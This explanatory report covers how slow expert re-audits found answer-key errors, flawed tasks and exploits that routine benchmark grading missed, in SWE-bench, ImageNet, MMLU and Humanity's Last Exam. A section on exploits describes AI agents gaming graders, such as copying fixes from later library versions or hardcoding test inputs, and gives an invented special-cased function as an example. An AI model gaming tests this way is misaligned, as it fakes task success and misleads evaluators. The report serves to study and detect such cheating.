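# Slow expert re-audits that found errors and exploits missed by routine grading

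## What routine grading checks and what a slow re-audit adds

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run each new model on these tasks and publish the share it solves, which people read as a measure of ability. One comparison can involve thousands of answers, so scoring has to be quick and cheap. Usually a program does it by running tests on code or matching answers against a stored key. Sometimes a second model does it, or a person with a few minutes per item. This report calls all of these methods routine grading.

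In a slow re-audit, people with more time, expertise or access than the routine grader recheck tasks or answers that have already been graded. Researchers have re-audited exam questions, bug-fixing tasks and the logs of AI agents (models that work in many steps, using tools such as a command line). These re-audits often changed the measured success rates. Some rates rose because the routine grader had rejected good work, and others fell because it had accepted bad work.

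### How a coding benchmark grades

Much of this re-auditing has examined SWE-bench and its successors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. GitHub users report bugs and request features by writing issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code (a pull request), and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They split each one into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which contains the rest. The gold patch is the original human-written fix and serves as the reference solution.

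The model receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch. It does not see the tests that grade the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the model's patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model's patch breaks anything else.

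A script does the grading. It restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing result counts as a failure.

Nobody reads the patch, and the script does not compare it with the gold patch, because programmers can fix most bugs in more than one way and Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the original. Grading therefore depends entirely on the tests, which can be few. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more, so in the other 60% a single test is the only check that the model has fixed the issue. Regression tests are more plentiful, with a median of 51 per task, but Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can pass every test and still introduce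 new bugs. Developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, and did not design them as an exam.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, offer a neat way to think about what can go wrong. Take three sets of behaviours: B(T), which the tests check; B(P), which the task description requires; and B(G), which the gold patch exhibits. In a well-formed task,

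B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The tests check only what the description requires, and the gold patch does everything required plus some incidental things. Passing shows only that a patch behaves correctly on B(T). A patch that breaks something in B(P) outside B(T) is bad but still passes.

The opposite error comes from tasks that are not well-formed, where the tests check something outside B(P). In a case OpenAI describes, an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The issue does not call for a warning, but the hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the model cannot read.

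### Answer keys and model judges

Many benchmarks have no code to run and are graded by comparing answers with a key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very hard academic questions with known solutions, in multiple-choice or exact-match form so that a machine can mark them. This type of grader extracts the final answer from the model's response, tidies its format and compares it with the key. When the wording of an answer can vary, a model often makes the comparison. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, a pattern-matching rule extracts the multiple-choice answers, and a model judges whether short answers are equivalent to the key. If the question or the key is flawed, the grade is unreliable even when the matching works well. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026), which re-checked Humanity's Last Exam, lists common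 defects such as ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, and keys whose unit or format does not match the question.

Answer matching also fails, because a program that compares strings of characters may mark "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites an audit in which four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites of the right answer. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Giving a multiple-choice answer in words instead of the option letter could be enough to cause a mismatch.

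Model judges, by contrast, tend to err by accepting wrong answers. One study in the survey tested both kinds of grader on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a model judge produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon. Test suites also tend to err towards accepting, though Gupta and Joshi think the direction depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its type.

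### False fails, false passes and exploits

A *false fail* is a correct submission that the routine grader rejects. A *false pass* is a submission that the grader accepts although it is wrong or the model obtained it by an exploit. A *flawed task* is a task whose grade can disagree with the correctness of the work. The fault may lie in the wording, the tests, the answer key or the test environment. For example, a correct patch can fail because the environment has the wrong version of Python. Overly strict tests produce false fails and low-coverage tests produce false passes, so the percentage of flawed tasks alone is not enough to determine whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

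An *exploit* is a way to get the score without doing the task as intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divides exploits into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer, for instance by downloading a later version of the library in which the bug is already fixed. In grader gaming, it submits something that satisfies the scoring program but not the purpose of the task. A solution counts as either kind only if it violates the evaluator's intent. CAISI's *Background* to the same work treats whether the model understood that it was violating that intent as a separate question.

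A fix copied from a later version of the library is a false pass even if the code is excellent, because the score is meant to show that the model can work out the fix. A reviewer could study the patch closely and find nothing wrong, because the evidence of copying is in the *transcript*, the full record of the agent's actions, outputs and visible reasoning.

One simple form of grader gaming is the *special-cased test*, a test that passes because the code recognises the test's own input and returns the expected answer. Here is an invented example. A user reports that a function gives February 28 days in 2024, a leap year. The fail-to-pass test asks about 2024 and expects 29. A regression test asks about 2023 and expects 28. The model submits this:

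```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 2024:
        return 29
    return 28
```

Both tests pass, but the function is wrong for every other leap year. The model did not need to see the hidden test, because 2024 appears in the issue. Real tests can be about this narrow. In one SWE-bench task that OpenAI presents as a good example, the fix added a single check, on the exact expression quoted in the issue. CAISI has found models adding test-specific logic in real runs.

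The February task is a *hackable task*, which means its tests accept at least one wrong solution. It would be hackable even if no model ever submitted such a solution. Hackable tasks are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that got a known-wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports exploits in 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks (22%). Both figures are probably underestimates, because failing to find an exploit does not rule one out. They also do not measure how often models cheat when nobody asks them to.

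### The false-pass share and the miss rate

Suppose routine grading passes 60 of 100 submissions and fails the other 40. A slow re-audit of all 100 then finds that 12 of the passes and 30 of the failures are bad.

| | Good work | Bad work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Failed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The *false-pass share* is the fraction of accepted work that is bad, here 12/60, or 20%. The *miss rate* is the fraction of bad work that the grader accepts, here 12/42, or 29%. The two are easy to confuse because both have the same 12 submissions in the numerator. Yao and colleagues report a false-pass share of 34.4%, the fraction of 4,487 passing runs that violate a requirement of their task. The false-positive rate in Gupta and Joshi is a miss rate, since it is the probability that a grader accepts a response given that it is wrong.

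The false-pass share does not determine the miss rate. With the same 12 bad passes, the miss rate is 12/52, or 23%, if all 40 failures are bad. If the tests are so strict that only 6 of the 40 failures are bad, it is 12/18, or 67%. The false-pass share is 20% in both cases. If an audit looks only at passes, any estimate of the miss rate therefore needs other information or an assumption about the failures.

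In the table, 22 of the 100 grades are wrong, yet the published score would be 60%, close to the true 58% share of good work. The scores are close because the false passes and false fails happen to nearly cancel.

The errors may not keep cancelling out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines the use of automatic grades as a model's training signal. In its experiments on a simplified learning problem, the share of accepted answers rises while the share of correct ones eventually falls. An audit can detect this decline by separating correct answers from accepted errors, which the training record cannot do.

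### What "slow" can consist of

The simplest thing a slow re-audit adds is more time per item. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024, it gave developers time to get to know each codebase they worked with. A re-audit also adds expertise. Zhai and colleagues had subject specialists assess the question, the answer and the worked reasoning separately before a second group of experts made the final decision.

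The number of independent reviewers also differs. OpenAI used three per task in 2024 and at least six for the re-audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), where another team re-verified any issue that a reviewer flagged. The rule for combining reviewers' labels matters too. In 2024 OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, and under a rule like that, adding a reviewer can raise the number of flagged tasks but not lower it.

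Access is a separate advantage, because some problems are invisible without it. When OpenAI re-audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, five engineers reviewed each task. They worked from the description, the tests and the gold patch, and formed a view before reading the transcript or the automated analysis. Being able to run code also helps a great deal. Someone reading the February function has to notice the bug, but anyone who can call it with 2028 gets the wrong answer immediately. In the SWE-bench Pro re-audit, OpenAI's investigator agents could run tests inside each task's environment.

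A second round of fast grading is a poor substitute for a slow re-audit. *JFinBench* re-graded its answers with a different model judge and got closely matching scores. That is mildly reassuring about the choice of judge, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much independent information as two independent votes. Fast reviewers are more useful when they have access to more material. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes reviewer models that receive the whole transcript, the original score and the reference solution. People then validated the successful cheating that CAISI reported.

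Slow reviewers are fallible too. Zhai and colleagues left more than a quarter of the exam's questions undecided even after their expert review.

### Auditing failures and auditing passes

What an audit can find depends largely on which submissions it re-checks, since only failures can contain false fails and only passes can contain false passes. In the table above, an audit of the 40 failures would find 10 good submissions and raise the score from 60% to 70%. An audit of the 60 passes would reject 12 and lower the score to 48%. Both audits would be accurate, but either one alone would move the score further from the true 58% than the original 60%. Their percentages also measure different error rates, one among failures and the other among passes.

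Real audits are usually better suited to finding either false fails or false passes. OpenAI's 2026 re-audit took 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, a sensible sample for finding false fails but a poor one for finding false passes. The 2024 screening examined tasks instead of submissions, but it also focused more on false fails. Reviewers rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but had only a free-text field for flagging tests that a model could easily game.

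*SWE-Bench+* (2024) re-examined only runs that had passed. Three of its authors independently compared 251 passing patches with the gold patches, with access to logs and transcripts, and the study classed 12.75% as incorrect and 14.74% as incomplete. Yao and colleagues also re-examined only passing runs, using an automated audit. Because of that restriction, their corrected score could not have risen, and it fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

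## Label errors found by re-checking standard test sets

If an answer key is wrong, the routine grader rejects correct answers and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. Researchers documented this on a large scale in older test sets for image and text classifiers. Each item has a label, such as "tiger" for a photo or "positive" for a film review, and a program scores a model by comparing its predictions with the labels. People mostly assumed the labels were right.

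### Ten test sets, an algorithm and a crowd

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, six of images, three of text and one of sound. Two of the datasets have about 10 million and 50 million items, so checking every label by hand was not feasible. They first used an algorithm called confident learning to flag labels that might be wrong.

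The algorithm needs a model that gives every possible label a probability for each item, without having trained on that item. The threshold for each label *j* is the model's average probability for *j* across the items labelled *j*. An item with a different label counts as a likely *j* if its probability for *j* is at or above that threshold. For example, if the model gives "tiger" an average probability of 0.8 on photos labelled "tiger", a photo labelled "cheetah" that gets 0.9 for "tiger" counts as a likely tiger. From these counts the algorithm estimates the fraction ρ of the *n* items that have a wrong label. It then flags the ρ*n* items for which the probability of another label most exceeds that of the given label.

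Five workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then independently judged each suspected error. They saw clear examples of the given label and of the algorithm's alternative, and chose the given label, the alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues recorded an error unless at least three of the five chose the given label. The workers spent about five seconds per image and the whole exercise cost $1,623, so this was more a second fast check than a slow one.

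| Test set | Suspects checked | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 (sample) | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
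| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 (sample) | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Label error rates average 3.3% across the test sets. Workers confirmed an average of 51% of the errors flagged by the algorithm, but the rate ranged from 15% to 90% across sets, so a flag is much more reliable in some sets than in others.

The errors counted here are also of several kinds. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, the workers agreed on the alternative label for 1,428, decided that both labels fitted for 597 and that neither fitted for 293, and reached no majority on the remaining 598. In IMDB, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority. Some of those are probably reviews that nobody could confidently call positive or negative, a flaw that relabeling can't fix.

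Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after removing the errors, and the order barely changed. On the 1,428 images with an agreed replacement label, however, correcting the labels changed the order drastically. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. NASNet-large had reproduced the wrong label on 19.6% of these images, against 6.5% for ResNet-18. One explanation the researchers offer is that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the bigger ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. These results are suggestive, but the replacement labels were initially suggested using a ResNet-50, which may favour similar networks.

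### Why flagged items give only a floor

The true error rate of a test set is the sum of two parts:

error rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share not flagged × error rate among the rest).

Crowd workers checked only the labels flagged as suspicious. In ImageNet, 10.9% of labels were flagged and 53.6% of those were confirmed as errors, which is 5.8% of all labels. Unflagged labels may also contain errors, so 5.8% is a lower bound, as it would be for any audit that re-checks only suspicious items.

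There is also reason to expect the second part to be large, because the algorithm flags an item only when a model's prediction differs from the item's label. A model that learned from labels with the same systematic mistake will tend to repeat the mistake, in which case no reviewer sees the item.

Northcutt and colleagues also measured label errors among ImageNet's unflagged images. They and an experienced data labeller reviewed 1,000 of these, one from each class, mixed with 934 flagged images, without knowing which were which. They looked up unfamiliar classes, discussed every disagreement, and took an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with five for the crowd. They found a label problem in 16% of the unflagged images, which raises the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to roughly 20%.

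Applying the experts' rates to the whole of ImageNet gives a total of about 19% of images with a label problem, but in half of these both the given label and the alternative fit the picture. Around 9% of all images would have a label that is simply wrong. Among the 160 unflagged images with a problem, both labels fitted in 91.

The floor also depends on reviewers confirming errors correctly. On the 934 flagged images that both groups saw, the crowd's three-of-five rule gave 453 errors and the experts found 386. If the experts were right, the crowd confirmed somewhat too many, and the flagged images contribute about 4.5% to the error rate instead of 5.8%. This difference is small next to the 14 points the algorithm missed, but it means that a quick confirmation step can set the floor too high.

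### Reviewing everything a top model got wrong

A year later, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every ImageNet mistake made by ViT-3B, a good image model. ImageNet gives each photo one label even if the photo shows several things, so the study used a 20,000-image version for which an earlier expert panel had listed multiple acceptable labels. ViT-3B scored 96.3% on this version, with 676 apparent mistakes.

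The earlier panel had judged only older models' predictions, so nobody had assessed 221 of ViT-3B's mistakes. Five of the researchers judged all 221. They could consult a labelling guide and look through other photos of the class, and they discussed every image on which the vote was not unanimous. The paper's title refers to a photo of unbaked bagels that was labelled "dough" and that a model called "bagel". In another photo, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a landmark bridge in the background, and an image search showed that taxis there were the same model of car with the same style of number plate. The panel decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the prediction was correct or the original label was wrong.

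The panel then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes and removed another 158. At most 81 of those could have been new predictions, so the earlier experts had already rejected at least 77. This happened partly because the earlier panel wrote its labelling guide only after its first review, and some of its decisions did not fit the guide. In total, 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct, unclear or badly labelled, and ViT-3B's score rose to 97.9%. A second model, Greedy Soups, produced 198 predictions that still needed review, and 92 of them (46%) also turned out to be correct, unclear or badly labelled.

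So nearly half of these apparent mistakes were not clearly mistakes, and many were correct answers marked wrong. The panel rated about 40% of the remaining 378 as major errors, meaning a person who understands the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

Since the panel looked only at failures, the score could only rise. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed images where the models agreed with a wrong label, a gap much like the one in the flagging algorithm. This also affects their comparison with people, because the panel reconsidered all the models' mistakes, while the human labeller's answers were simply re-scored. On 1,000 images, the relabelled set puts ViT-3B at 97.8% and Greedy Soups at 98.6%, ahead of the best human labeller from the earlier study, whose score rose only from 97.3% to 97.4%.

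### MMLU, subject by subject

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) re-checked MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a language-model test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from freely available online sources. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject, 5,700 in all. The random sample includes questions an algorithm might not have flagged as suspicious, so the estimated error rate is not a lower bound like the one for ImageNet.

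For each question, the experts asked whether the wording was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the key. They searched for the original source and, failing that, for evidence in textbooks and on official websites. Weighted by the size of each subject, 6.49% of the questions had an error of some kind. The rate varied enormously:

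| Subject | Questions with any error (of 100) | Of which wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 |
| Business ethics | 14 | 0 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 |
| Median of the 57 subjects | 3 | – |

Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no errors. Virology, logical fallacies and college chemistry together account for about a third of the errors the experts found, and the causes there look mundane. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and whoever converted them put the end of the question into option A and lost option D. In formal logic, one answer key accepts (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* and rejects *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C*, which is the same formula.

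Only 1.42% of MMLU questions have a wrong answer key in the strict sense. The most common problem is an unclear question (2.47%), followed by more than one correct option (1.54%). A model can still get the intended answer to an unclear question, so the overall error rate of 6.49% is not the number of points a perfect model would lose.

Gema and colleagues report that removing the flawed questions changes the model rankings in the worst subjects, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, goes from 16th to joint first in virology, but the old rank comes from a long public leaderboard and the new one from a comparison of ten models. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the models in joint first place answered just one more correctly than those in joint fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score falls from 0.91 to 0.43, which removing flawed questions cannot explain.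 A score of 0.91 on the original 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers, but 0.43 on the 83 sound ones means 47. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way a program extracted the answers.

In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should score lower on questions with a faulty answer key. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised these questions and their answer keys during training.

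The experts agreed reasonably well on which questions had errors. Three of them labelled the same questions in five of the worst subjects, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. Questions in global facts were harder to settle. For example, one reputable source supported the answer key on a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia in 2013, and another contradicted it.

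### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Leading models were soon scoring above 90% on MMLU. With 6.49% of its questions flawed, the test had little room left to distinguish the best models. The later re-checks, from 2025 and 2026, concern a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues built it from questions submitted by academics and other specialists. A question went to human review only if several leading models failed it. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached review.

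The reviewers had graduate degrees. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help contributors improve it. In the second, the organisers and reviewers chose which questions to include. But reviewers did not have to fully check a contributor's worked solution if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for research-level questions. The review was therefore better at catching badly designed questions than wrong answers. Phan and colleagues ran a bug bounty after release to find remaining errors.

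The difficulty filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question looks difficult and passes the filter. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter lets through 190 sound questions and practically all 50 flawed ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. These numbers are invented, but any test that selects for questions models are marked wrong on has this problem to some degree, which puts a heavy burden on the human review that follows.

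### The FutureHouse re-check and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a re-check of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Specialists in both fields compared the answers and their worked solutions with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse combined this human review with AI analysis and also released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the questions. It attributed the errors to the question writers' incentives.

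The 29% applies only to text-only questions in these two fields. It measures how often answer keys conflict with the literature, which is roughly but not exactly how often they are wrong. Published papers can be mistaken or out of date, and a key can be wrong without any paper contradicting it.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own expert review and reported the results in a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of all questions and on about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. Both figures are well below FutureHouse's 29%, but much of the gap seems to come from how the two groups counted disagreements. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question. If they count every question on which at least one reviewer disagreed with the key, their figure for the subset rises to 25%, just under the lower end of FutureHouse's range.

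The number of experts who must dissent before a key counts as disputed can greatly affect how many correct keys are disputed. Suppose three experts check 100 keys, 10 of which are wrong, and each expert independently judges any given key correctly 90% of the time. If one dissent is enough, the panel disputes about 34 keys, 24 of which are correct. If two are required, it disputes about 12, of which only two or three are correct. When most keys are correct, even good experts make many mistaken objections because they have so many correct keys to misjudge.

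Phan and colleagues give two further reasons why a dissenting expert may be wrong. Some contributors based questions on knowledge from hands-on research, which may not be in any paper a reviewer can find. Some multiple-choice questions also ask for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer who looks for the best answer in general may reject the official answer even though it is the best of the five listed.

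These are fair points, but they also help the people who wrote the exam. If outsiders cannot check the answers, users of the benchmark have to take much of it on trust. Probably between a sixth and a quarter of the chemistry and biology answers are bad enough for competent specialists to dispute, but the true error rate is uncertain because nobody has a better answer key to compare against. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they intend to keep updating.

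### A verified version of the whole exam

The largest re-check so far is HLE-Verified, in which Zhai and colleagues had specialists review all 2,500 HLE questions. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times. Consistent failure could prompt another expert review, but the team did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer key was right.

The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided. For the repairs, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them or combined them. The accepted questions make up 27% of the exam, but more may be sound, because a question was accepted only if there was positive evidence that it was valid. Not all of the repaired questions had wrong answers. Many repairs fixed notation, and some changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

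The models' results on the text-only questions give a rough estimate of how many repairs affect scoring. On questions where the wording or the answer key changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. Over the whole text-only exam, it gained 9.95 points. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam, and results from most of the other models imply almost the same figure. This is higher than the 15.4% in Phan and colleagues' own review, as expected, because it includes questions with unclear wording but a correct key.

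The seven models with full results gained 7.8 to 11.5 points on the whole exam. The old keys had clearly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The order of the models hardly changed, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first and Grok 4.1 last both before and after the correction. Correcting the labels in ImageNet also changed the scores more than the ranking.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Repaired questions were not re-tested against the original difficulty filter with their new answer keys, so they may be easier than the exam was meant to be. Models also suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they favoured the models' suggestions, that would raise the models' scores.

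Some of the old keys were demonstrably wrong. In one mathematics question, the key's formula failed on small cases that the reviewers worked out by hand or machine. Other keys are debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips do the two calculations in different ways and the results differ by tiny amounts. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware could reasonably defend the old answer, and the question's contributor may have wanted to test that practical knowledge.

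Expert review can also settle more in some fields than in others. Among the questions they did not accept at once, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answer keys and 38% of the biology and medicine keys to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they marked between two-thirds and three-quarters of the answers as uncertain.

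## Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified: the 2024 screening and the 2026 re-audit

Overly strict tests in SWE-bench reject correct solutions, much as a faulty answer key marks correct exam answers wrong. OpenAI noticed this problem in 2024, when it wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could work on their own. Some tasks looked nearly impossible, so the company hired software developers to screen them. Eighteen months later, it had to check the screened tasks again.

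### The 2024 screening

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three people labelling each task separately. Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled.

They rated how unclear the issue description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most. A 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task, and a single such rating was enough to remove it. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major flaw.

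At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. With other flaws included, the screening removed 68.3% of all tasks. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31.1% of tasks had both problems. This overlap is unsurprising, since a vague description leaves more requirements to be set arbitrarily in the tests.

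About 540 tasks passed the screening. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those estimated to take more than an hour to fix, chose the rest at random, and released the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Only 45 of the 500 were estimated to take more than an hour.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new set. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores within groups of tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose there too, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which fits the idea that the screening removed unsolvable tasks and not just hard ones.

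Still, the discarded tasks can't all have been unsolvable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived, those tasks account for about 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must come from discarded tasks, which means it solved roughly 8% of them. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict but accepted that to get a clean set.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

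By early 2026 the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins said she believed the engineers could also see what the models had submitted. She said a flaw is much easier to find when you have a very capable agent's best attempt to look at than when you consider the task in the abstract.

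The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description omits | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the annotations that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user's code contained `a: str = None`, and the diagram was supposed to show `a : String`.

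The developer who fixed this put some of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The name appears nowhere in the issue. If a model writes an equivalent function under another name, Python stops at this line with an import error and never runs the tests in that file, so the patch fails even if it draws the diagrams perfectly.

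The example of a wide test is sympy-18199. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *n* = 5, *a* = 17² and *p* = 17, it did not return 0, even though 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0.

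This bug is small and clearly described, but the original pull request fixed three issues and the task description contains only this one. The pull request also made the function work when *p* is a composite number such as 15, where *x*² = 1 has four solutions (1, 4, 11 and 14). The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

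Both flaws are easy to see once someone points them out. Yet both tasks are in SWE-bench Verified, so all three developers who screened each one in 2024 must have rated its description and its tests 0 or 1.

If the three developers missed flaws independently and each caught 80% of the flawed tasks, all three would miss only 0.8% of them. Even if every discarded task was truly flawed, only about nine flawed tasks would then have slipped through, but OpenAI found 82. Either individual developers missed far more than 20% of the flawed tasks, or they tended to miss the same ones. OpenAI's Mia Glaese told Latent Space that the three reviews per task were necessary and that maybe there should have been more. But extra reviewers working the same way would have helped less if developers tended to miss the same flaws.

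### From 138 tasks to all 500

If the engineers were right that the 82 tasks are flawed, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed. The share could be higher because the re-audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the tasks that o3 had trouble with. The re-audit doesn't support extending it to the whole set, which would give 297 flawed tasks. Selecting tasks that a model fails raises the share of flawed ones, as the difficulty filter did in Humanity's Last Exam.

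Even 16.4% is well above an earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI. In June 2025, Brand and Denain judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, between 5% and 10%. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate (35%) to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Applying it also to the tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved gave 10%.

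The reviewers thought they were being strict. In one case, they counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned a bug with negative hours but the tests also checked negative minutes, a mismatch many engineers would have accepted.

Some of the gap comes from the samples. Brand and Denain started from a smaller pool of failures, and if 59.4% of their 85 tasks had been flawed, the flawed tasks alone would have made up 10% of the benchmark. But they found a much lower rate in their pool, 14 out of 40 sampled tasks. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since that result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%.

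The more likely explanation is the depth of the review. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, and another team re-verified every problem they flagged. Brand and Denain inspected the tasks on their own, as part of a broader report on what the benchmark measures.

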